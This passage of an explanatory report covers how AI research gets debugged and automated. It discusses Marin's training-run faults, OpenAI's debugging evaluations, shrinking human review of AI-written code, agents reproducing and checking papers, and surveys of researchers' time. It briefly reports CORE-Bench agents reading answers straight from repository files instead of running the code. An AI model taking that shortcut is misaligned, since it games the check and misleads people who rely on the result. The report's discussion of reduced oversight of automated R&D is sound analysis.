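Meanwhile, the team looked for warning signs in the logs. The size of the gradient was usually about 0.2, and loss spikes tended to follow steps on which it was much larger. Marin's code scaled down only gradients above 1.0, so the team lowered the limit to 0.2 at around step 56,400, but the spikes continued. In the logs, the size of the parameter update also jumped before the gradient did. From about step 72,200 the code limited any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average, and the team also tried skipping such updates. These measures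 may have made the spikes smaller, but they didn't stop them. The team also switched off the limit by accident for several thousand steps, which may have made things worse.

Near step 80,000 the loss jumped and did not return to its old level. The team went back to a checkpoint and tried several fixes. Skipping the bad step didn't help. Rebuilding the optimizer state steadied the run for a few thousand steps, but then the spikes came back. Replacing the optimizer with Muon looked promising until the loss began to climb.

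The remedy that worked was QK-Norm, a change to the model's attention layers. These layers score how relevant each earlier token is to the current one by multiplying two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. The scores can become extreme if these numbers grow, so QK-Norm rescales both lists to a standard size before they are multiplied. The team added it to the model from step 80,000, kept the existing parameters, and warmed up the learning rate again over 1,000 steps.

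The loss jumped at first because the model had never trained with the rescaling. It recovered within 300 steps, and the spikes disappeared. Marin reported at the time that the recovery took about 6.5 billion tokens, but gave the figure as 10 billion in a later retrospective.

This shows that QK-Norm was enough to stabilise the run, but not that its absence was the whole cause of the spikes. Marin's trial with 70 billion parameters had been stable without it, and Marin notes that the Llama 3 team seems to have trained much larger models without it. Different settings might also have prevented the spikes. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token, that trained on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

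### Two quieter faults in the data

At step 160,000, Marin began the final stage of training, in which the learning rate falls and more carefully chosen text is added. 32,000 steps later, the model did well on most tests but scored only 55% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison.

When the Marin team tested the same model with differently formatted questions, the score looked much more reasonable. They then suspected the data and found GSM8K test questions in a file used in training. They had already changed the code to leave the file out, but the cluster still held an older copy of the dataset that included it. The questions in the file lacked the calculation marks found in the standard test. The team thinks that training on these questions lowered the score, because the model had learned the unmarked version and so did badly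 on the marked one.

The second fault appeared near step 190,000, when the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there. The loss on held-out text didn't change, which pointed to the training data and away from the model. Marin's code chose the order of the data with the formula

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

where x is the position in the training order, N is the number of blocks of data, and a has no common factor with N. This uses every block exactly once and takes almost no memory. However, if a is small, neighbouring positions get neighbouring blocks. With N = 1,000, a = 3 and b = 0, the first 100 positions get blocks 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 297, all from the first third of the dataset. If similar texts are stored together, the model reads long stretches of one kind.

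The team discarded the 32,000 steps and repeated them from step 160,000 with a better shuffle and different mathematics data. The GSM8K score rose to 69%, and a coding score rose from 29% to 43%. The team made both changes at once and later added Python code to the mix, so the scores can't show how much each change helped.

The discarded steps used 1.074 trillion tokens, equal to a sixth of the 6.4 trillion that the finished model was trained on. By the usual rule of thumb, the discarded steps took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the compute used to train Chinchilla. The failed restarts during the loss spikes used only 0.02 trillion tokens by Marin's approximate count, because the team kept the first 80,000 steps.

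| Question | How Marin answered it | Training thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Does anything precede the loss spikes? | Logged sizes of gradients and updates | None |
| Will tighter limits on updates stop them? | Changed the settings and kept training | None |
| Are the optimizer's records or the optimizer at fault? | Restarts from a checkpoint | About 0.02 trillion tokens |
| Will QK-Norm stop them? | Restart, which became the main run | None |
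| Why is the GSM8K score so low? | Second prompt format, then a search of the data | None for the diagnosis |
| Why did the training loss shift? | Comparison with the loss on held-out text | None for the diagnosis |
| Do clean data and a new shuffle help? | Repeat of the final stage | 1.074 trillion tokens |

Logs were good for finding what happened first and for telling a data problem from a model problem, but they couldn't show whether a fix would work. The team's best lead from the logs, the jump in update size, turned out to be a symptom, since limiting the updates did not remove the cause.

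The two faults that wasted the most compute could have been found with almost no compute. Searching the training files for test questions would have turned up the GSM8K file, and an ordinary computer could have listed the blocks in each batch before training began. Checks like these would not have predicted the spikes.

### OpenAI's tests of research debugging

OpenAI has turned its own past faults into a test for its models. The 2025 GPT-5 system card, the safety report published with the model, describes OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day and took a team more than a day to solve. They include unexpected losses of performance, strange training measurements and subtle bugs, and some influenced the outcome of large training runs.

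For each of the 20 problems, the model gets access to the code and the files left by the runs, and has to diagnose and explain the problem. OpenAI scores models by pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. The thinking version of GPT-5 scored highest, at 2%. Solving one problem in a single round would give 5%, so the score must be an average over several rounds.

By September 2026 OpenAI had dropped the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a review found some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. GPT-5's score therefore understates how well it could diagnose faults. The size of the understatement depends on how many problems were unsolvable, which OpenAI doesn't say.

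The replacement uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78%). OpenAI calls this a meaningful improvement on its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but says it is below the level that would indicate High capability in its risk framework. The rise from 2% to 78% doesn't measure progress, because the problems are different and some of the new ones took people only hours.

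Both tests contain only faults that people had already found. The same code could contain another mistake like the one in gradient accumulation, and the score would not reflect whether the model found it. OpenAI partly addresses this with six tasks that require the model to rediscover misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment without any hint about what to look for. A high score on the other tasks shows that the model can explain a known failure, which is a large part of debugging, but it is weaker evidence that the model would notice a fault when the run looks normal.

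### More code and less review

Code review is meant to catch faults before a run starts. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it goes into the shared code. Review uses no experiment compute, but it takes a reader's time, and AI tools have increased the amount of code to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technical head set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer's pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

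AI explained only part of the growth. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, AI use accounted for a rise of about 1.46 times. Developers also chose when to start using the tools, so the exact effect is uncertain. Someone still had to review the extra code, whatever its origin.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
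| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Based on the totals and the shares in the table, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

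The company saw no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss slow-growing problems. The measures would also miss a fault like the gradient-accumulation one, because developers can't reverse a fault they haven't noticed.

AI reviewers get around the shortage of human readers, but they use inference compute. Spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. The spending covers writing code and any other use of the tool, so it doesn't show how much review costs.

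Evidence from AI research code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories from AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traceable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific accounts seem to be responsible for most of it. The review rate fell from about 50% to below 30% for a group the study calls fleet operators.

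*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found even less scrutiny. Most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review, and those from contributors who owned little of the code got through faster than those from core members. Open-source maintainers may check code without leaving a formal review, so both studies probably understate how much of the code people read.

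### How many people can debug at once

Reading is easy to divide among many workers. After Marin's bad spike, one person could have compared the size of the updates with those in earlier spikes, another could have looked for unusual text in the batches, and a third could have searched other laboratories' reports for similar failures. None of them would have needed to restart the run. AI agents could examine hundreds of such hypotheses at once, using only inference compute.

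Testing the remedies is harder to divide among researchers. Every thousand steps of a Marin restart took about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, twice what Porian and colleagues used for their whole project of more than 900 runs. The rebuilt optimizer records seemed to work for a few thousand steps before they failed, so a shorter test would have wrongly suggested that they worked. A laboratory without enough spare chips to try several remedies at once has to choose the most promising, and extra labour is useful mainly for improving that choice.

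Faults also appear one after another. Marin couldn't have seen the shift in training loss near step 190,000 while the run was failing at step 80,000. The correction to gradient accumulation was also followed by further fixes. Transformers' *Fix `num_items_in_batch` not being an integer* explains that the code for counting tokens returned a value that could be on a different GPU from the loss and crash the run. In May 2026, Transformers' *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* corrected the count, with Claude Opus 4.7 as a co-author. The old count had apparently included the first token of each text, which the model never has to predict. For a text of ten tokens, that would make the loss 10% too low.

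Suppose a run has three faults, and each becomes visible only after the previous repair and another day of training. Each fault has eight possible causes, and an engineer needs a day to check one. One engineer who has to check them all takes 3 × (8 + 1) = 27 days. Eight engineers take 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 days, which is 4.5 times as fast. Even if more engineers could find each cause immediately, the three days of training would remain, so no number of engineers could finish more than nine times as fast as one.

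The limit is looser for faults that don't hide one another. Different people can check the loss calculation, the order of the data and the list of training files on the same afternoon, before the run starts. Repeated checks of the same code help less and less. If each independent reader has a 30% chance of spotting a mistake, ten of them will find it 97% of the time, and the next ten can add at most three percentage points. Copies of one AI model probably miss the same mistakes, so they would add less than independent readers.

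Small tests before a run can also miss faults that depend on scale. Marin's trials at 22 and 70 billion parameters were stable, but the model that failed was between those sizes. Some faults will therefore first appear in the main run, where diagnosing them takes little compute but confirming a repair takes thousands of steps.

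## AI agents that reproduce and check published research

Because published papers are already available, someone could start a thousand AI agents on the same day to check a thousand of them. Whether this would work depends on how well agents can check a paper and how much human time it takes to verify their findings.

### Reproducing a result from its code and data

The simplest check is to run a paper's own code on its data and see whether it gives the same numbers. This often fails because a software library has changed or a file is missing. In a 2022 challenge, volunteers could fully reproduce only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data.

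*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results. It uses 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science from CodeOcean, a website where researchers deposit code and data together with the software needed to run them. For each paper, the agent answers questions about the output, such as a network's accuracy after ten rounds of training. The same questions are asked at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest, the agent gets the finished output and only has to find the answer. At the middle level, it gets a recipe for rebuilding the software environment. At the hardest, it gets only the code, the data and a short instruction file, so it has to install the right libraries, work out which script to run and fix whatever breaks.

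An agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly. Some programs give slightly different results each time, so Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times by hand and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of a further run 19 times out of 20. If the three runs give accuracies of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, the standard formula gives a range of about 0.86 to 0.96, and any answer within it counts as correct.

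The tasks are independent, so each can run on its own virtual machine. Using hundreds of machines at once shortened a test from over 20 days to hours. In September 2024 the best agent passed 60% of the easiest tasks and 21% of the hardest.

### How agents came to solve CORE-Bench

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 42% of the hardest tasks with the benchmark developers' scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it passed 78%.

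Carlini also found faults in the grading. When the three manual runs gave the same number, the prediction interval had no width, so an agent could fail over a rounding difference in the last decimal place. Some questions were ambiguous, and one paper needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. The developers regraded eight tasks by hand and removed one, which raised the score to 95%. They declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* and explained that they had missed these faults because early agents rarely got far enough to run into them.

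Other faults made agents look better than they were. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) searched the agents' logs and found 20 tasks in which an agent could read the answer from a file in the repository without running anything, and 15 tasks with other errors. After they repaired or replaced the faulty tasks, one agent passed all 39 tasks in the new version and several others failed only one. Two agents also passed all 19 tasks in a second set, mostly from engineering and physics. The conclusion that agents can do this kind of work therefore still held after the corrections.

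The leaderboard page *Claude Code* lists a cost of $87.16 for running Opus 4.5 on the 45 original tasks, or less than $2 per paper.

CORE-Bench is easier than checking papers in general because its developers chose only papers whose results they could reproduce, which *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls a clear selection bias. The developers also left out any code that took more than 45 minutes to run. An agent reproducing Porian's 900 training runs would save labour but need as much compute as the original team used.

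A successful rerun does not show that a paper is right. An agent that reran Kaplan's experiments exactly would have got the same exponent, because the code would have included the same long warmup.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested agents on less convenient papers. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers, and were randomly assigned to work by hand or with an agent on each paper they attempted. Working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with an agent. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the agent sessions did. The agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 sessions. However, the evaluators were also authors on the study, and they had no verified results to check the agent's work against.

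On the repaired benchmark, five agents passed 93% of the tasks on average but put their own confidence at only 32%, and that confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures. If a thousand such agents each reproduced a paper, about 70 would be wrong, and their stated confidence wouldn't help anyone find them. Comparing each result with the published number helps, since a match usually settles whether the agent succeeded. When the numbers differ, someone has to find out whether the error is in the paper or the agent's work.

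### Finding errors without an answer to compare

A suspected mistake in a proof can't be checked against a published number. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected real errors into a benchmark called SPOT, which tests whether language models can find such mistakes.

1. They gathered the explanations attached to withdrawn papers, and readers' comments from PubPeer, a website where people report suspected faults in published work.
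2. A language model kept only the comments that pointed to a specific place in the paper and that a reader could verify from the paper alone. Son and colleagues then removed older papers, which the models might have seen discussed in their training text. This left 273 papers.
3. They kept an error only if the paper's own authors had acknowledged it.
4. Two separate groups of people checked what remained, which was 91 errors in 83 papers. Of these, 32 had led to a retraction and 59 to a published correction.

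Each model read the whole paper, including the figures, and listed every error it could find. A report counted as correct only if it described a known error and gave the right location. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its reports were correct. These rates imply that it made a little over 300 reports to find 19 errors.

The scoring counts any alarm that isn't on the list as false, even if it points to a real mistake that nobody had reported. This seems to make little difference, since experts who checked the alarms on two of the papers found only one real mistake missing from the list, a wrong unit. In a typical false alarm, o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations in a chemistry paper, but one was the concentration before mixing and the other after.

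Newer models find more errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer-science papers. A single pass found 55.2% of them. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the harder ones, found 89.7%. The paper compares these results with o3's 21.1%, but that figure covers all kinds of error, including duplicated images. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6% in four attempts. The new test also used a more lenient grader, and newer models may have read the retraction notices during training. The paper doesn't report how many false alarms this test produced.

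In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, then ran GPT-5 again to discard false alarms. They checked 316 of the remaining alarms by hand, and 263 (83.2%) were real mistakes. In a separate test, the system found 60% of the planted mistakes.

The gap between 6% and 83% is partly due to different definitions of success. SPOT counts only errors serious enough for a correction or retraction, whereas Bianchi and colleagues counted any real mistake, including a wrong cross-reference. Their human checkers considered 86 of the mistakes substantive, which is 27% of all the alarms. That share is probably lower for papers in general, because Bianchi and colleagues sampled only papers in which the system had already flagged something substantive.

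### What the alarms cost to check

If 10% of alarms are real and a person needs half an hour to check each one, checking a hundred alarms takes 50 hours and finds ten real errors, or five hours per real error. In general, if a share p of alarms is real and each takes time t to check, the checking time per real error is t/p. The table applies this formula to the measured rates, again assuming half an hour per alarm.

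| Source of the rate | Real errors per 100 alarms | Checking time per real error |
|---|---|---|
| o3 on SPOT, serious errors | 6 | 8.2 hours |
| The example above | 10 | 5 hours |
| Bianchi and colleagues, substantive mistakes | 27 | 1.8 hours |
| Bianchi and colleagues, any mistake | 83 | 36 minutes |

The half hour is an assumption. A wrong unit takes a minute to confirm, and a gap in a long proof could take days.

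Running more agents produces more alarms to check. Four passes of o3 found 37.8% of SPOT's errors, or about 34. If few alarms repeat, four passes produce about 1,260 alarms, which take 630 hours to check. Checking takes about 8 hours per real error found in the first pass, and roughly 30 hours per additional error found in the other three.

Generating the alarms costs almost nothing compared with checking them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro read ten papers with 100 planted errors for about 30 cents. It caught 42 of the errors and listed 203 findings, which would take a person about 100 hours to check at half an hour each. If p is the share of findings that are real errors and t is the hours needed to check one, N people can confirm at most N × p/t errors per hour. Once the checkers are fully occupied, adding agents therefore helps only if it raises p or lowers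 t.

Checkers who are short of time may also be less careful, as the reviewers of company code were when they had twice as many changes to handle.

Google eased part of the shortage by sending possible errors to the people who could check them fastest. Before the submission deadlines of two computer-science conferences, it offered authors a review of their own manuscripts, and the tool reviewed over 4,700 of them. Of the 733 authors who answered a survey for the machine-learning conference, 35.4% said the tool had found a significant gap in their theory, and 31% said they had run new experiments because of it. Only 64.8% considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual. Authors who liked the tool may also have been more likely to answer. The reviews need no compute for experiments, but they can lead authors to run experiments that do.

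### Agents on unpublished research questions

Finding an error in a finished paper is a narrower task than producing a finding. Some of the researchers who had read the airline benchmark's logs tested the broader task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The two papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

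Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use and money for GPUs to work on each of two questions. One was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to warn that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite. This was better than predicted by nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand, who had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors scored the papers two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

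The reviewers objected mainly to the reasoning. The first agent had studied a handful of personality traits that seemed hand-picked, and it gave little justification for its training data. The second had tried several warning signals inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both papers were also very hard to read.

According to the logs, the agents gave up on their best ideas too early. The first planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The second rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests, and never tried a fundamentally different one in the remaining time. Both left more than half of their credit for model use unspent, so money doesn't seem to have held them back.

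The agents asked AI reviewers for comments throughout, and those comments included many of the objections that the human experts later raised. But the AI reviewers listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review.

The evidence is limited to two questions. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the team are known to doubt that runaway AI progress is near. A further run on the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same weaknesses, although it spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company limits its use for AI research. A larger sample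 would be hard to get, since experts need days to grade each paper.

### Whether judgement will stay scarce

AI agents can rerun the code from many papers at once, one agent per paper, and compare the results with the published numbers. People are needed mostly where the numbers disagree. Choosing a question and judging whether a finding is valuable still depend on a small number of experts.

This limit may last. The agents in the reproduction tests couldn't tell their successes from their failures, and the AI reviewers in the NeurIPS test were more lenient than the experts, mostly returning a weak reject where the experts rejected outright. The number of papers is also growing much faster than the number of qualified reviewers is likely to. Jayaram and colleagues estimate that submissions to three large AI conferences will rise from about 45,000 in 2025 to 74,000 in 2026. Human judgement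 is also an unreliable standard for training better AI judges. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers in 2021 disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The share of CORE-Bench's hardest tasks that agents could pass rose from 21% to 95% in 15 months. The second pass used by Bianchi and colleagues shows that models can do some of the filtering that people would otherwise do. Better evidence can also make each reported error quicker to check. For one of the retracted mathematics papers, Google's tool gave a concrete counterexample, which an expert can probably verify much faster than a vague objection to a proof.

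The AI reviewers' criticism of the two NeurIPS attempts suggests that models may already be better at judging research than doing it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers could use such reviews to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Testing this would require giving AI reviewers a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers and comparing their verdicts with experts'.

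## How much of researchers' time goes to compute-light work

Researchers seem to spend most of their time writing code and finding out why it doesn't work, and few hours choosing research questions or judging the answers, which may be hard to automate. Writing and debugging code needs little compute, but that doesn't mean most AI research could expand without more chips. The evidence about hours is also weak. It consists of interviews, staff surveys and records of how people use AI tools. Nobody seems to have published a study that timed AI researchers at work and separated debugging, analysis, writing and waiting for runs.

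### Owen's eight researchers

Owen interviewed eight people for his 2024 study, for about an hour each. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry laboratories. Two were in open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. He found them through their publications, his existing contacts and referrals.

All eight researchers called engineering and debugging time-consuming, but the senior ones spent less of their time on this work because they had moved towards managing others. Six stressed that planning is very important to a project, but Owen gathered from their descriptions that it is quick. He gave no figure for planning because it overlaps with designing experiments and reading other people's work.

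The percentages in Owen's study come from a different question: he described two jobs that an AI agent might one day do alone and asked interviewees how much of their time that would save. In one job, the agent replaces a model's attention layers with sparse attention, a variant that needs less compute, then trains the model a little further and measures the result. In the other, it fixes an error in the timing of operations on a GPU.

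For the sparse-attention job, answers ranged from "60% of my time" to "hours or days in a multi-month project". Five people leaned towards the high end and three towards the low end. The person who said 60% had spent at least a month implementing different kinds of sparse attention, so Owen's example fitted that person's work unusually well.

Most interviewees were reluctant to estimate how much time debugging takes. One said about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails as debugging. Multiplying that by the 60% figure would put debugging at 42% of a working week, but the two percentages come from different people, and the 60% includes running the experiment as well as writing the code.

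From descriptions like these, Owen concluded that agents able to do such jobs might automate half of researchers' working hours. Neither he nor his interviewees measured any hours. He calls the estimates approximate and speculative, and suggests recording researchers' screens to get better ones. One interviewee also proposed tracking how researchers spend their time, so that tests of AI systems cover the right tasks. Another pointed out that neither of these jobs involved building datasets, which takes a lot of research effort.

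### Waiting for runs

Forethought's five interviews seem to contradict Owen's. When the interviewer asked what would hold back a company with 900 times the research labour, most of the researchers named the time experiments take to run. One said compute was already the limit because a backlog of jobs was waiting for chips.

Both sets of answers can be right, because Owen asked where people's hours go now and Forethought asked what would be left if those hours cost almost nothing. Each of Forethought's researchers chose a past project that had taken at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone with the extra labour. These answers imply a rough share of time spent waiting. Suppose that waiting for runs took a share w of the project's calendar time and labour took the rest. If labour goes thirty times as fast, the project takes

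w + (1 − w)/30

of its old length. A project that goes ten times as fast takes a tenth of its old length, so w is about 7%.

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Waiting share implied by the formula | Speed-up of experiments without bugs | Speed-up from smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 66% | 1.3× | 1.05× |
| 2 | 2× to 10× | 7% to 48% | 1.5× to 2× | More than from fixing bugs |
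| 3 | 8× to 11× | 6% to 9% | 2× to 5× | 10× |
| 4 | 10× | 7% | 2× to 5× | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | No estimate | | 1.05× | 1.15× to 1.2× |

The last two columns apply only to the experimental part of a project. The implied waiting shares are probably too low, because the formula holds run times fixed, while the researchers expected extra labour to shorten them too. If better experiments also halved the time spent waiting, a tenfold speed-up would imply a waiting share of 14% instead of 7%.

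Some of the spread comes from the word "bug", which the researchers emphasised could include mistakes other than coding errors, such as running an experiment and then realising that the question was misguided. Scale also matters. They said that small experiments are usually limited by coding time, whereas large ones lose little time to bugs because people test the code at small scale first. Researchers may therefore spend most of a project on code if they train small models, but most of it waiting if they train large ones.

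The estimates are imprecise, even within one interview. Researcher 3 thought that better allocation of people and chips alone would speed up a project 10 to 100 times, but gave 8 to 11 times as a conservative estimate for all the changes together. Forethought found the five interviewees through its professional contacts and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, so like Owen's they predate the coding agents researchers use now.

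### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

More recent evidence comes from the laboratories themselves. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and used an automated tool to analyse 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code. The transcripts came from both February and August, so they also allow a comparison over time.

In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, 55% of respondents used Claude for debugging every day, 42% for understanding code and 37% for implementing new features. The survey offered five answers for each kind of task, from "never" to "daily", so someone who asks Claude about one error message every morning and someone who debugs with it all day would both have ticked "daily".

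The share of transcripts in which people used the tool to build new features rose from 14.3% in February to 36.9% in August, and the share for designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. A transcript could belong to several categories, so the other categories' shares need not have fallen. These shares don't measure time, because each transcript counts once regardless of length and waiting for a run leaves no transcript.

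Anthropic then gave each August transcript a single main category and compared teams. The security team used Claude Code mostly to understand code (48.9%). Non-technical staff used it mostly for debugging (51.5%), such as sorting out network problems. The pre-training team helps train Claude, and 54.6% of its transcripts were about new features. Much of that work was running extra experiments.

That last finding is the most useful for judging what extra labour does. When a tool sped up coding for the people closest to the training runs, they used some of the saved effort to run more experiments, which need more compute. Surveyed staff overall estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have happened. Some of that work, such as documentation and small tools, needs no experiment compute, but Anthropic doesn't report what share.

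A task's share of transcripts can also fall while the total amount of that work rises. Anthropic's separate study of Claude Code users in many occupations found that the share of sessions spent debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. If, for example, people held 100 sessions a month at the start, 40 of them for debugging, and 300 at the end, 60 of them for debugging, the share would have halved while the number of debugging sessions rose by half. Anthropic warns of the same problem in the staff data, where its sampling could measure only relative changes.

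Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. They reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of task and producing considerably more. Some spent much more time on tasks when using Claude, because they had to clean up its code or work out what it had done. Anthropic couldn't tell how people used the time they saved.

The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. Of the 132 responses, 68 came from notices in internal chat channels and 64 from direct messages to 207 people. The answers weren't anonymous, and the respondents were rating their employer's product. Anthropic also cites METR's finding that experienced developers working on code they knew well overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

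A later survey of Anthropic's staff, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, has similar problems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk, and objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them. If staff can't accurately judge how much a tool speeds them up, their memory of how many hours they spent debugging may not be much more accurate.

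### The share of research that Claude leads

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, introduced an R&D Automation Index that rates how far AI carries out the company's research and development. The index doesn't rely on a survey, and its ratings use a scale from Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, no person is involved.

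According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. In August, 26% of the work reached AL4, meaning Claude led it, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% reached AL3 or higher, and none reached AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged two weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

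The index measures who does the work, so it can rise without any change in the kind of work. Repairing a training script is still run-supporting work even if Claude does it from one instruction. The index also doesn't measure human hours, since a task that Claude leads may take its supervisor five minutes or an afternoon to check. Work that leaves written records is probably also easier to rate than time spent thinking.

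OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from the same month, comes closer to a breakdown by kind of task. It reports that the coding agents' output contained a great deal of code and very little high-level planning. But an agent can write a thousand lines of code while its user reads a one-page plan, so output overstates the share of users' time spent on code and understates the share spent on planning. The output data also don't show how long people spent intervening in the agents' work.

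METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A doubling could come from more labour, more chips or better ideas. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

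### One researcher's week

Suppose a laboratory did record its researchers' hours, and the researcher who wanted to remove duplicate documents spent a 40-hour week on her twelve-run sweep. The hours below are invented, but they follow Owen's estimate that writing and debugging code takes up half of researchers' time, and his interviewee's estimate that debugging takes 70% of that half.

| Work | Hours |
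|---|---|
| Planning the sweep | 4 |
| Writing code to remove duplicates and train the models | 6 |
| Debugging | 14 |
| Launching and watching the runs | 4 |
| Analysing the twelve results | 5 |
| Meetings and messages | 5 |
| Refitting an older set of results | 2 |

On four GPUs, the twelve runs take ten hours. She starts them in the evening, so waiting doesn't appear in the table.

The sweep took 33 of the researcher's hours, and she spent the other seven on unrelated meetings and refitting. If an AI agent took over all the writing and debugging, each sweep would need only 13 hours of her time. She could then complete about two and a half sweeps in 33 hours, using about 100 GPU-hours instead of 40.

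If her laboratory lets her use 200 GPU-hours a week, she gets two and a half times as many results with the agent. If it lets her use only 40, she was already using all of them, so the agent frees 20 hours of her time but doesn't let her run more sweeps. Her working hours before she had the agent were the same in both cases, so we can't tell from a record of them which GPU limit she has.

A large share of time spent on code shows, at most, that labour limits the number of runs today. It may not show even that, because a researcher whose job is stuck in a queue will probably write code for the next one. Researchers could spend most of their day coding even in a laboratory whose chips are always busy. To find out whether labour or compute is the limit, the laboratory would also have to record how long finished code waits for chips and how long chips sit idle for lack of finished code.

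Most of the time in the table goes to supporting runs, and that seems to be true of AI development generally. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into two broad categories. One of them, engineering, consists of writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Nearly all of this work serves training runs.

The value of the work isn't proportional to the hours either. Planning takes four hours of her week, but if she has chosen a question that nobody needs answered, the other 29 hours on the sweep are wasted. Six of Owen's eight interviewees made a similar point about early decisions. An agent that improved only her planning would save at most 10% of her time, but it could raise the value of every GPU-hour she uses.

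### How accurate a time share would have to be

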